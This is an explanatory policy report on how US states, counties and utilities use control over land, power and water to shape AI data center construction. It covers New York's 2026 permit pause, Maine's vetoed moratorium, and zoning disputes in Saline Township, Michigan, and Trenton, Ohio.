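# State and Local Control over Land, Electricity and Water as Leverage over AI Data Centers

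## Who controls land, power and water for AI data centers

An AI data center is one or more buildings that hold the specialised chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It needs land, a lot of electricity and, in most designs, water. US states, counties and cities make most of the decisions about all three. The federal government regulates the interstate power grid, owns large tracts of land and, since 2025, has pressed for faster data center construction. Zoning boards, utility commissions and water departments acquired their powers to deal with factories and housing estates, not AI. Their decisions now affect how much computing capacity, or "compute", AI companies can build, and where.

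### How large the facilities are

Engineers and regulators usually size a data center by the electric power it draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts), because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) equates 100 MW with the needs of about 80,000 American households. The industry classes sites of that size as "hyperscale", its term for the largest facilities, but the biggest AI sites draw far more. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), put the largest one operating in November 2026, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about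 2,263 MW in 2028.

Those figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and they cover only the computing equipment. Epoch AI multiplies them by roughly 1.2 to 1.4 to estimate a whole site's peak draw, including cooling. A campus with a 500 MW grid connection would therefore have about 360 to 420 MW for its computers. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's industry tracker, *AI data centers*.

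*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers of all kinds used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. It forecasts 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8%, within a range of 521 to 843. The forecast is based on shipments of chips and servers and does not account for changes in regulation or in the availability of grid power, so it reflects how much electricity the industry will want, assuming data centers can find places to connect.

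Water use varies more from site to site because it depends on how the operator removes heat from the chips. The Congressional Research Service cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that a 100 MW American data center consumes about 530,000 gallons a day, including 190,000 on site and the rest elsewhere, such as in generating its electricity. At that rate, a 500 MW campus would consume about 950,000 gallons a day on site. These figures are averages across cooling methods. Evaporative cooling uses a lot of water, mostly on the hottest days, when other demand for water is also high. Air-cooled chillers use none but need more electricity, so a developer who cannot get water may ask the utility for more power.

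### Why time is scarcer than electricity

Developers can build data centers faster than utilities can extend the grid to them. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. New power plants and lines typically take several years longer, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a briefing for Congress by Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026). The American grid has spare power for most of the year because planners size it for a few very hot afternoons and very cold nights. If a utility finds that a new customer would endanger supply in those hours, the customer waits until the utility has built more. A data center that agrees to use less power at those times may be able to connect sooner. Google has said there are limits to this because hospitals and other customers depend on its machines.

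Price seems less likely than delay to limit the power supply for AI data centers. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) points out that energy costs little compared with chips, so companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power, and supply should follow demand. xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days by installing its own gas turbines. However, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that while slow grid connections are pushing American developers towards on-site gas, only about a fifth of those projects have begun clearing land or building. A site that relies on its own gas plant has to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it needs, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand, and turbines are in short supply. Lawson and colleagues cite an industry database in which a quarter of planned data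 center capacity is due to have its own power supply; by mid-2026 about 2 GW of that on-site power, or 2.2%, was running.

Most developers still want a grid connection, and they want it soon. If the chips cost far more than the electricity, a year's delay costs a developer more than a high power price does, so any public body that can impose a delay has some leverage. Difficulty getting power already seems to affect where companies build. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), a report by the power industry's research institute, EPRI, describes new capacity emerging outside the established markets and interprets it as a sign that developers, particularly of large training centers, now put more weight on access to power and land.

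### One 500 MW project and its approvals

Suppose a developer wants to build a 500 MW campus on farmland outside a mid-sized city. At full power, it would use as much electricity as 400,000 households. The approvals overlap, and developers often start talks with the utility before the neighbours know about the project, but the steps come roughly in this order.

The developer first buys the site or takes an option on it, often through a company whose name does not reveal who is behind it. If the zoning code does not allow data centers there, the county board or city council has to rezone the parcel or grant a special permit. If the site lies outside the city limits and needs city water, the city may insist on annexing it (moving the city boundary to include it). Courts generally give elected bodies wide discretion to refuse a rezoning or an annexation, but much less to refuse a permit to an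 applicant who meets every written condition. The *Data Center Model Policy Guide* from We Build Progress, an advocacy group that favours bans and moratoria (temporary halts on approvals), describes the zoning and permitting stage as typically the only one that requires public hearings. The National Association of Counties' *The "Backslash Backlash"* (2026) cites a May 2026 Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans did not want a data center built near them.

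The developer also needs a utility's agreement to supply the site. In most places one company has a monopoly on delivering power within its territory, and in exchange it must serve the customers there at prices a regulator has approved. State utility commissions regulate investor-owned utilities, while city-owned utilities and cooperatives mostly answer to their own councils or boards. The prices and conditions make up the utility's tariff. Several commissions have begun to write separate terms for "large loads", customers that need so much power that, under the ordinary terms, households might end up paying for the equipment built to supply it. A utility with a duty to serve cannot refuse the campus just because people dislike it, but the commission can decide what the campus pays and what its developer must promise in advance.

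Then engineers study what 500 MW would do to the grid. This study, the agreement that follows and the physical work of connecting the site are together called interconnection. A customer drawing several hundred megawatts usually connects to the high-voltage transmission system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). The transmission provider therefore generally conducts the study, although the local utility may do it where it owns the connecting equipment. Since 2003, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has set the terms on which power plants connect. It has no uniform procedure for large customers, though in June 2026 it ordered the regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules or propose new ones. If the study shows that a new transmission line is needed, state agencies normally have to approve the route,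 which adds more time.

A data center campus will almost certainly get its water from the local public system. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) reports an estimate that public water systems supply 97% of the water that American data centers use on site. Many states require these systems to serve anyone in their area if they have the capacity and the water rights. Some states let them set conditions or decline certain uses, as long as they treat similar customers alike. Capacity can be a real obstacle. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers and public water systems, quotes a representative of the water authority in Newton County, Georgia, as saying "we just don't have the water". It also puts the cost of three recent water upgrades for large technology companies at nearly $1 billion, more than many small systems can afford. A developer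 who prefers to drill a well or draw from a river must instead apply under state water law, which often takes longer than connecting to a public system.

The environmental permits also come mostly from the state, even where the underlying law is federal. State or local agencies issue most air permits under the Clean Air Act. A grid-connected campus usually needs a minor permit, mainly for its backup diesel generators. Virginia had more than 660 data centers in November 2025, and its environmental agency listed 184 construction permits for air emissions, the vast majority of them for backup engines. A campus that burned gas around the clock could face a much stricter review as a major source of pollution. If construction would fill in wetlands, the developer needs a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, except in certain waters in Michigan and New Jersey, where the state issues it. On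 private land, this is the only approval in this sequence that a federal agency ordinarily grants itself, and the state usually still has to certify that the work meets water-quality rules.

State and local governments also control tax breaks. State legislatures exempt servers from sales tax, which matters a great deal to a business that replaces its servers every few years, and local governments reduce property taxes. We Build Progress considers tax breaks the point at which localities have the most leverage, because they have no obligation to grant them. The developer Applied Digital dropped a planned project in Deuel County for lack of tax incentives, according to the South Dakota Legislative Research Council's *Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). But at least 37 states offer some tax incentive for data centers, according to *State approaches to data centers are diverging quickly* (2026),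 a survey by the advocacy group Independent Women, so withholding one may be more likely to send a project to another state than to prevent it.

### Federal, state and local authority

The Federal Power Act divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales (power sold for resale). The states regulate retail sales (power sold to its final user), local distribution lines, the siting of power plants and utilities' obligation to serve. Because a data center uses the power it buys, regulators have long treated it as a retail customer under state oversight, like a steel mill or a refinery, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. This division becomes awkward at 500 MW, because the state oversees the customer while FERC oversees the transmission line it plugs into. FERC's authority over wholesale power does not extend to most of Texas,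 because the grid there does not exchange power with neighbouring states.

Counties and cities have less secure authority than states because the federal Constitution does not mention them and they hold only the powers their state gives them. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court held that a state may change or withdraw a municipality's powers at will, subject to the state's own constitution. Some states grant localities broad "home rule" and others grant only specific listed powers, but a legislature that wants data centers can usually narrow a county's power to refuse them. Lawyers call this preemption, a term that also covers federal law displacing state law.

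The federal executive has no such power over the states. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, as Donald Trump did in July 2025 to speed up permits for data centers. Scarboro and Miller (2026), in *Federal AI Data Center Policy Meets Resistance from State Lawmakers*, observe that these orders do not override state authority over land use, zoning or utilities. To override that authority, the federal government needs an act of Congress or an agency acting within powers Congress has already given it. Otherwise it can offer federal land or bargain. The White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies promise to pay the full cost of their power, had more than 300 signatories by August 2026 but no means of enforcement. By then New York had declared a statewide pause on new hyperscale sites, and by April 27 states were advancing bills to make developers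 cover energy costs and report their use. The administration regards AI as a race with China, but it depends on state and local governments to allow the data centers to be built.

### Compute as a point of control

The idea that governments might steer AI through its hardware predates the current fights over data centers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of it. Chips are physical objects, so their owners can deny others access and inspectors can count them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to restrict. Large clusters of chips also need so much power that they are difficult to hide, and a handful of companies dominate the key steps in making chips. The paper argues that a government could use these properties to see who is developing powerful AI, influence who gets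 to build it and how fast, and enforce rules against reckless development.

Not all of that applies to land, power and water. A utility or a county does learn early that somebody plans a very large facility, and it can refuse to connect it. But sites are far less concentrated than the supply of advanced chips. Developers can choose among fifty states and some three thousand counties, many of which want the tax revenue. A zoning board also controls buildings and megawatts, not what the machines compute, and it has no ready way to tell whether a data center is training a dangerous model or processing a hospital's records. Sastry and colleagues recommend that controls on compute exclude small-scale and non-AI uses, but a pause on all large data centers cannot make that distinction. Any leverage these powers give states is over AI's quantity, location and cost, and only indirectly over its safety.

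Leverage in this sense is the ability to stop or delay computing capacity, or to set conditions on it, in a way its owner cannot cheaply avoid. Five questions give a way of measuring it:

1. **Can the power stop a project?** A refusal counts for less if the project would have failed anyway, and many do. Lawson and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs analysis from May 2026 which expected only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time.
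2. **Can it delay one?** With the record for site size doubling every ten months, a campus that would have been among the largest in the country may be an ordinary one if it opens two years late.
3. **Can it attach conditions?** A state might require a developer to pay for new lines, or to accept curtailment, which means reducing or stopping its draw from the grid on order. What matters is whether anyone can enforce the condition once the campus is running.
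4. **Can it reach a facility that already operates?** Zoning mostly cannot, because a developer who has built lawfully generally acquires a vested right to carry on under the old rules. Electricity terms can change later, and the federal operating permits that large polluters need expire after five years at most.
5. **Can the owner avoid it by moving or by supplying itself?** Moving to the next county may cost a few months, moving to another region rather more, and generating power on site means finding turbines and obtaining an air permit. Nor does a company need all its chips in one place. Ostrovsky expects that developers who outgrow any single power supply could link several data centers by fiber-optic cable and train one model across them, in which case a state that turns away a very large campus might see its capacity reappear as several smaller ones elsewhere.

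## New York's statewide pause and Maine's vetoed one

A state can also refuse to process any large project for a time. New York became the first to do so on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop work on permits for new data centers of 50 MW or more. Maine's legislature had approved a broader pause that April, but the governor vetoed it.

### The June bill

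New York's legislature acted before the governor did. Advocates had asked for a three-year ban. WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that legislative leaders settled on one year in the last week of the session and merged the freeze with several other data center bills, which Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called a compromise. Both houses passed the *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) on June 4. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) puts the vote at 102 to 39 in the Assembly and 44 to 16 in the Senate, though TechInformed's *New York May Temporarily Freeze New Large Data Centers* gives the Senate vote as 43 to 17.

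For one year after taking effect, the bill would bar the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) from issuing any new permit, registration or other approval to a data center with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. It would exempt renewals and any project that had started construction by the effective date.

The rest of the bill is permanent. A developer would have to hold a public hearing in the host community at least three months before DEC could approve a large data center, and disclose the expected energy use, water use and tax incentives beforehand. Electricity and water utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate customer class and charge that class the full cost of serving it. Data centers of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030, rising to two thirds in 2035 and 90% in 2040. Developers would also have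 to pay construction workers prevailing wages, use American steel, and fund improvements such as heat pumps and drinking-water projects in the towns where they build.

The bill's dates don't suit the usual purpose of a freeze, which is to give the state time to write rules. DEC would have up to 18 months to finish its environmental report on the industry, so the one-year freeze could end six months before the report appeared. Utilities would have until June 2030 to put the new customer classes fully into effect. Some would move sooner, because the utility commission could not approve any other price change for a utility until it proposed such a class. Even so, a developer who waited out the freeze might well get a permit before the state decided what the project should pay for power.

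### How the executive order works

Hochul neither signed nor vetoed the bill. Her staff called it complicated and said an executive order was the fastest way to act while talks with legislators continued, according to the law firm Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

Executive Order No. 62 directs DEC to hold applications "in abeyance", neither granting nor refusing them. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) sets out the terms. The order covers new data centers and expansions that meet the 50 MW threshold, and applies only to discretionary permits, which DEC can grant or refuse on its own judgment. For a data center, these would typically be air permits for backup generators and permits to withdraw water or build in wetlands. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education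 or research. The research exemption includes quantum computing and Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*.

DEC continues to process pending applications that it declared complete before July 14. Other pending applications wait, even if the developer has already broken ground. The June bill would have let developers who had broken ground continue.

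The pause ends when the Department of Public Service, which regulates utilities, submits a final "generic environmental impact statement" and its findings. This kind of statement assesses a whole class of projects instead of one site. Here it must cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and the department must take public comment and hold a hearing before submitting it. Hochul has said the process will take about a year, so most accounts call the order a one-year moratorium, but Foley notes that the order sets no fixed deadline, and the pause will last longer if the study runs late. Hochul could also shorten the pause, since a governor can amend or withdraw an executive order without the legislature.

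The order also began work on the terms developers will face after the pause. It gave the state's economic development agency 60 days to write guidance for towns that negotiate with developers over local hiring, infrastructure and community funds. It gave the Department of Public Service the same 60 days to form a working group on interconnection. It also told the department to consider ways of making data centers pay in advance for grid upgrades, reduce their use when power is short and contribute to an insurance pool. The pool would help cover the cost of equipment that a utility builds for a customer who then leaves or never arrives. The department only has to consider these measures, whereas the June bill would require it to act.

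The order's main gap is local permits. A developer who needs no discretionary approval from DEC can proceed with only a town's approval, however large the project. Few 500 MW campuses could avoid needing DEC's approval, but a developer might do so by using batteries instead of backup generators and buying water from a public system. Another might plan a 49 MW site to stay below the order's threshold. Foley warns that the bill, which has a 20 MW threshold, could still cover such a project if the governor and legislature reach a deal. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law organisation that welcomed the order, asked the state to make sure it left developers no gaps.

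### What the bill would add in December

The June bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision six months later. In September, Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, counted it among more than 750 bills passed that session. After Hochul won re-election in November, the climate coalition NY Renews, in *Gov Hochul* (2026), was still asking supporters to press her to sign it. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, reported that a bill with strict rules for data centers was on its way to her desk on December 2. This appears to be the June bill, since New York's legislature often sends bills to the governor months after passing them. The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.*, expected her to veto it by the end of the year because she had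 issued the order as an alternative.

Besides changing the threshold, the bill would impose a freeze lasting a year from the day the governor signed it. The freeze would run into December 2027, perhaps several months after the order's pause had ended, and she could not lift it alone. The bill would also cover data centers that already operate. New York has more than 130, and the order affects them only if they expand. Under the bill, those of 5 MW or more would have to meet the renewable electricity targets, and existing operators would have two years to comply with new efficiency goals. These requirements might give the state more lasting influence than the freeze because they apply to data centers that are already running.

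### How much capacity is waiting

Hochul's order cites nearly 12 GW of data center requests in the queue of the New York Independent System Operator, the state's grid operator, as of May 2026. More than 8 GW of those requests arrived in 2025. At the Congressional Research Service's ratio of 800,000 households per gigawatt, 12 GW would supply 9.6 million households, which is more than New York has. The state's demand peaks at a little over 30 GW on the hottest afternoons.

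The bill sponsor's announcement, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), gives a lower total of 9,682 MW, requested by 28 large data centers, or about 346 MW each on average. In *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, the monitoring group Data Center Watch (2026) describes the 12 GW as the total for all large electricity users, including data centers.

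None of these figures measures what companies will build. A developer who wants one campus may request connections at several sites, sometimes in several states, and go ahead with whichever it gets first. Others apply before they have land, financing or a tenant. Queues therefore contain duplicates and speculative projects, so the 12 GW is best treated as a generous upper limit on what the order could hold back. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) suggests a much smaller effect, since $10 billion would pay for five projects like the $2 billion one that a developer has proposed near Buffalo.

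How long the pause delays a project also depends on what else the project is waiting for. A campus that needs three years of grid studies and new lines can lose a year of environmental permitting and still open on the same day, provided the permits arrive before construction has to begin. Developers lose the full year if they already had land and power and lacked only DEC's approval. At the pace AI sites are growing, that year could matter a good deal to them.

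### Two projects in western New York

The largest project known to be at stake is a 500 MW data center, the same size as the example in the previous section. Stream Data Centers wants to build the 2.2-million-square-foot facility at STAMP, an industrial park in rural Genesee County, close to the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's territory. The pause applies to the project because DEC had not declared its applications complete when Hochul signed the order, according to a group of opponents in *Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca respond to NY moratorium on data centers* (2026).

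Stream has not abandoned the project. The hydrogen company Plug Power is selling Stream land at STAMP for $142 million, and Plug Power's chief executive said the sale would go ahead despite the pause, Ashley (2026) reports in *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*. This is some evidence that Stream expects to build eventually, although the final deadline for closing the sale is not until March 2027. The project was still proposed on December 4, when Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers* (2026) presented it as an exception to the ban. That conflicts with the opponents' account, unless the exception only lets Stream keep seeking local approvals, which the order does not cover, while its state permits are on hold.

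The other project is the $2 billion data center proposed for the Town of Tonawanda, a Buffalo suburb some distance from the Seneca territory. Hochul went to the town hall on July 20 to discuss the order (WKBW, *Hochul highlights data center moratorium amid proposal to bring $2B facility*, 2026). Two weeks later the town board voted unanimously for its own one-year moratorium on AI data centers (WKBW, *Town of Tonawanda approves one-year moratorium on data centers*, 2026). The town's moratorium complements the state's because the town controls the local approvals that the state did not pause.

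In the order's first five months, no developer appears to have cancelled, redesigned or moved a New York project because of it, and nobody appears to have challenged it in court. So far it has affected capacity only by delaying an unknown number of projects for an unknown length of time.

### Maine's bill and the Jay paper mill

Maine's bill, LD 307, would have gone further than New York's order. It would have stopped municipalities as well as state agencies from accepting or approving applications for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027, according to w.media's *Maine's Governor vetoes LD 307 bill that halts new data center development* (2026). During the pause, a new state council would have studied data centers' effects on the grid, electricity prices and the environment.

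Maine had little data center development to pause. It had nine data centers, and developers were exploring smaller projects than those in other states, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. The dispute centered on one of those proposed projects, a $550 million data center at a former paper mill in the town of Jay.

Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24. Her office's statement, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, says she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed this one if it had exempted a data center project at a former mill in Jay. The mill accounted for about 22% of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023, and earlier attempts to redevelop it had failed. The data center project was under contract and had several permits. Mills expected it to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least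 100 permanent ones. She argued that it would avoid the harm to ratepayers and the environment that worried the bill's supporters, because it would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment.

Representative Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, replied that protecting one project put all of the state's ratepayers at risk (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*). Seth Berry, who runs the advocacy group Our Power, called the concerns about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse" (Route Fifty, *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban*, 2026). An override needed two thirds of the legislature, and support for the bill had been well short of that (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The override attempt had failed by April 29.

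Legislators had refused Mills's request to exempt the Jay project. An exemption for a named project is hard to defend, since the next town with a closed mill will want one too. New York's order instead applies a general test of whether DEC had a complete application by a certain date. A similar test in Maine might have saved both the Jay project and the moratorium, if the developer's paperwork was far enough along.

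Mills kept some of the bill. She announced a council to study data centers and signed a separate law, LD 713, that excludes them from the state's business tax incentives. Maine therefore made data centers somewhat more expensive to build but didn't stop any.

| | New York's order | New York's bill | Maine's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| Approvals frozen | Discretionary DEC permits | All new DEC approvals | State and municipal approvals |
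| Projects that may continue | DEC application complete before July 14, 2026 | Construction started by the effective date | No exemption for Jay |
| End of the freeze | When the state finishes its study | One year after signature | November 1, 2027 |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Awaiting the governor's decision | Vetoed |

### Whether a pause is good policy

Hochul defends the order by saying the state needs time to develop a regulatory framework, as Hughes and Chayes (2026) report in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*. The argument has some force because approvals are hard to take back. Once a data center has its permits, it may run for decades, and if a utility builds lines and power plants to supply it, other customers may keep paying for them even if the data center closes early. Earthjustice warns about fossil fuel infrastructure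 for "proposed facilities that may never materialize" and says one in four New Yorkers already cannot afford their energy bills.

A state can set electricity prices without freezing environmental permits. Its utility commission can draft terms for large customers while DEC reviews generators, and can apply them to anyone who has not yet signed a contract for power. The freeze does not in itself reduce what other customers pay, and it leaves every request in the grid queue. But it does change the bargaining, because developers waiting for permits want the new rules finished quickly, while those who already have permits may do better if the rules take years. That is a reasonable case for a pause, but only if the agencies use the time, and a bill that gives utilities until 2030 to finish gives little reason to expect that they will.

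Opponents mainly fear that investment will go elsewhere. The Business Council of New York State predicted "significant adverse economic development impacts" from the June bill and objected to its "expansive and unworkable mandates", according to News From The States. Ed Nadeau, the head of the state's pipe trades union, worried about the construction jobs that union members would lose during the 12-month freeze but did not oppose the rest of the bill.

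How much investment would leave depends on why developers chose New York. A company building a training center mainly wants power and land, which it can find in other states, while one serving New York City's banks has more reason to wait. Stream's land purchase suggests that at least one large developer would rather wait than leave, but this kind of evidence is one-sided because companies that quietly drop New York don't announce it. Supporters of a pause can also argue that losing a data center doesn't matter much if other customers would have had to pay part of its bill. That argument is easier for the state as a whole to accept than for a town like Jay, which would lose the tax revenue and jobs.

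If projects move, the pause will do little to limit the country's total compute. If a 500 MW campus goes to Pennsylvania instead of Genesee County, New York loses some revenue and the AI industry loses some time. This matters to supporters who want to slow AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a nationwide pause on data center construction, cites AI's effects on the economy, privacy and children's mental health, along with "existential threats", in Long and Webb's *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (2026). New York's study does not cover any of these concerns.

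The industry's larger worry is that other states will copy New York. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Long and Webb that if a state as large as New York can stop issuing permits, developers have to assume that any state might. Each further pause would leave developers fewer places to move to. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objects that a blanket moratorium would give China the lead in AI. That objection deserves a serious answer if the pause is national, but it is weak against New York's alone, because developers can still build in Virginia, which already has about five times as many data centers as New York.

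## Zoning fights in Michigan, Ohio and Virginia

New York's order covers only state permits. Towns, cities and counties control zoning, and some were refusing data centers before any state declared a pause. Developers and neighbours often sue over these decisions, so a refusal gives a local government little leverage if a court would overturn it.

### How zoning decisions work

A zoning code divides land into districts and lists what owners may build in each. If a district's list includes data centers, a developer can build one there "by right", meaning that officials check the plans against written standards without a hearing on whether the community wants the project. Loudoun County, Virginia, long approved data centers quickly this way but has since moved away from by-right approval, according to Route Fifty's *Virginia built the digital capital of the world. Can governance keep pace?*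 (2026).

Some zoning codes allow a use only with a special permit. The local board holds a hearing and decides whether the project meets the code's criteria at the proposed site. The board can attach conditions, but it needs evidence to refuse the permit.

A rezoning moves the land into a different zoning district. Elected officials vote on it much as they do on any other local law, usually after a planning commission makes a recommendation. They may first have to amend the comprehensive plan, the locality's long-term policy on where different kinds of development should go.

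In many states, residents who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on a rezoning. In 2025, residents of Augusta Township, Michigan, collected 957 signatures to try to overturn a rezoning for a $1 billion data center. Ohio residents can also propose amendments to their city's charter, and the city council cannot repeal those amendments by itself.

### Saline Township, Michigan

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor. In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked the township board to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data center that would occupy 250 of them. The board refused on September 10 by four votes to one. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that the board's treasurer said the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that local fire and emergency services were not prepared for it. Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later.

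Related Digital had good reason to fight for this site because several high-voltage transmission lines already cross it, with enough unused capacity for the project. The lawsuit called this "probably the most important and unique" thing about the land. The company could have found 575 acres of farmland elsewhere, but it might have waited years for power.

The lawsuit accused the township of exclusionary zoning, which it said occurs when "a community unreasonably excludes a legitimate land use". American courts developed the idea largely to deal with suburbs that zoned out apartments and mobile homes, but in Michigan it covers other uses as well. A township there generally cannot completely exclude a lawful use for which there is a demonstrated need, even if that need is outside the township. David Landry, one of the township's attorneys, told residents that the court might look at all of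 Washtenaw County, The Sun Times News reported. The treasurer had objected that demand for data centers was regional and that the township had none of its own, an argument that may have helped the developer under Michigan's test.

The township's other weakness was that it had no industrial districts, so it could not point to another place for a data center. It could plausibly argue that Washtenaw County did not clearly need one, because a data center can serve people several states away, while a gravel pit has to be fairly near its customers. The court never ruled on the question because the township settled.

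Money seems to have decided the board's vote to settle. The plaintiffs' attorney warned that they might add a claim for damages. According to Planet Detroit, Fred Lucas, another of the township's attorneys, told residents that a northern Michigan township had recently received a $50 million judgment against it in a zoning dispute, though he called such outcomes "rare". A judgment of that size would have cost about $22,000 per Saline Township resident. Only the township supervisor, Jim Marion, voted against settling, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025) reported Lucas's statement that the vote did not mean the board supported the data center.

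The settlement took the form of a consent judgment, an agreement between the parties that a court then enters as its own order. The parties filed it on October 15, five weeks after the refusal. Planet Detroit (2025) gives the main terms:

- Related Digital pays $4 million into a farmland preservation trust, $2 million into a community fund and $8 million to fire services in the area.
- About 200 acres of the site remain farmland, wetland and open space, and the company may not expand the data center.
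- The data center uses no water for cooling, has its own well and waste treatment, and keeps its noise to 55 decibels.
- The company sets aside money to decommission the facility.

WEMU reports that the company must also fix neighbours' wells if its operations dry them out. The payments come to $14 million, or 0.2% of the project's expected $7 billion cost. Tim Bruneau, a resident who wanted the township to ask for far more or keep fighting, said the sum was "probably a joke for them". The township had already obtained the limit on water use and a decommissioning bond in negotiations before it voted, so its refusal did not win those two terms. Lucas responded that a township that lost in court would have had none of these protections.

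Residents then tried to reopen the deal. In January 2026 the board rezoned the site as industrial, believing that the court had ordered it to. Opponents could challenge the rezoning in a referendum, but the board reversed it later that month. "A court cannot order a municipal entity to zone any particular way," Landry explained, according to ClickOnDetroit (2026). The reversal left voters with no rezoning to overturn, and the project went ahead under the consent judgment. Another resident asked to join the case so that she could have the settlement set aside. She argued that the board had never voted in public on the settlement's final wording, and that the settlement amounted to a conditional rezoning, which the township's ordinance forbids. The Sun Times News (2026) reported that the judge turned her down. By then the developers had made a nonrefundable $40 million deposit to the utility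 DTE Energy and ordered $2 billion of equipment, according to Planet Detroit.

#### The power contracts

Related Digital had described its tenant only as a large American public company. The tenant turned out to be Oracle, and the site became part of Stargate, OpenAI's plan for a network of very large data centers. The site needs 1.4 GW, about as much as 1.1 million households use.

DTE could not supply that much without the state's approval. On December 18, 2025, the Michigan Public Service Commission conditionally approved two special contracts between DTE and Green Chile Ventures, the company buying the power. It did so without a contested case, in which outside groups can demand documents and file testimony (Davidson, 2026). State law allows the commission to skip that procedure for changes that will not raise other customers' costs. A spokesperson for the commission said its order required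 "the strongest consumer protections for a data center power contract in the country". Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because the public copies of the contracts were partly redacted.

Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, argues that the commission misread a narrow exemption. In March 2026, the commission unanimously refused to rehear or reopen the case (Michigan Attorney General, *Attorney General’s Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again*, 2026). Nessel appealed to the Michigan Court of Appeals in April, and in her August brief she asked it to overturn the approval. Environmental groups that are also challenging the approval say the contracts expose DTE's other customers to nearly $500 million in upfront costs (Davidson, 2026). If the court agrees with Nessel, the commission could still approve the same contracts after a full hearing, so her appeal is more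 likely to change their terms or delay them than to stop the data center.

The project was still under development in August 2026. By then the township board, which had refused the project less than a year earlier, had granted it a property tax reduction. A resident was also contesting the reduction, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026).

### Trenton, Ohio

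In Trenton, a small city in southwest Ohio, the city government approved a data center and voters then banned it. The city changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in an industrial district. The real estate company Prologis planned a building of nearly a million square feet there, drawing 250 MW and reportedly intended for Amazon Web Services. The city began approving the plans in September 2025 and on December 16 issued a zoning certificate, which formally confirmed that the code allowed the use. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) bases this timeline on Prologis's account.

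A neighbor appealed the approval in April 2026 and lost in June. Other opponents petitioned for a charter amendment, and when the city rejected their petition, they sued (DeLancey, 2026, *'They are afraid'*). The Ohio Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the question had to go to the voters (Kasler, 2026, *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters*). On November 3, about 80% of voters approved the amendment, which bans building data centers that draw more than 25 MW. Six days later, attorneys for residents demanded that the city revoke Prologis's certificate.

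Prologis sued the city in federal court on November 12, arguing that the amendment is unconstitutional and that vested rights protect a project that already has its permits. Vested rights make it safer to invest in buildings that take years to finish, but states disagree about when those rights begin. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, for example, the planning commission approved a data center under the city's old zoning rules, also on November 12, because the developers had submitted their plans before stricter rules passed in October.

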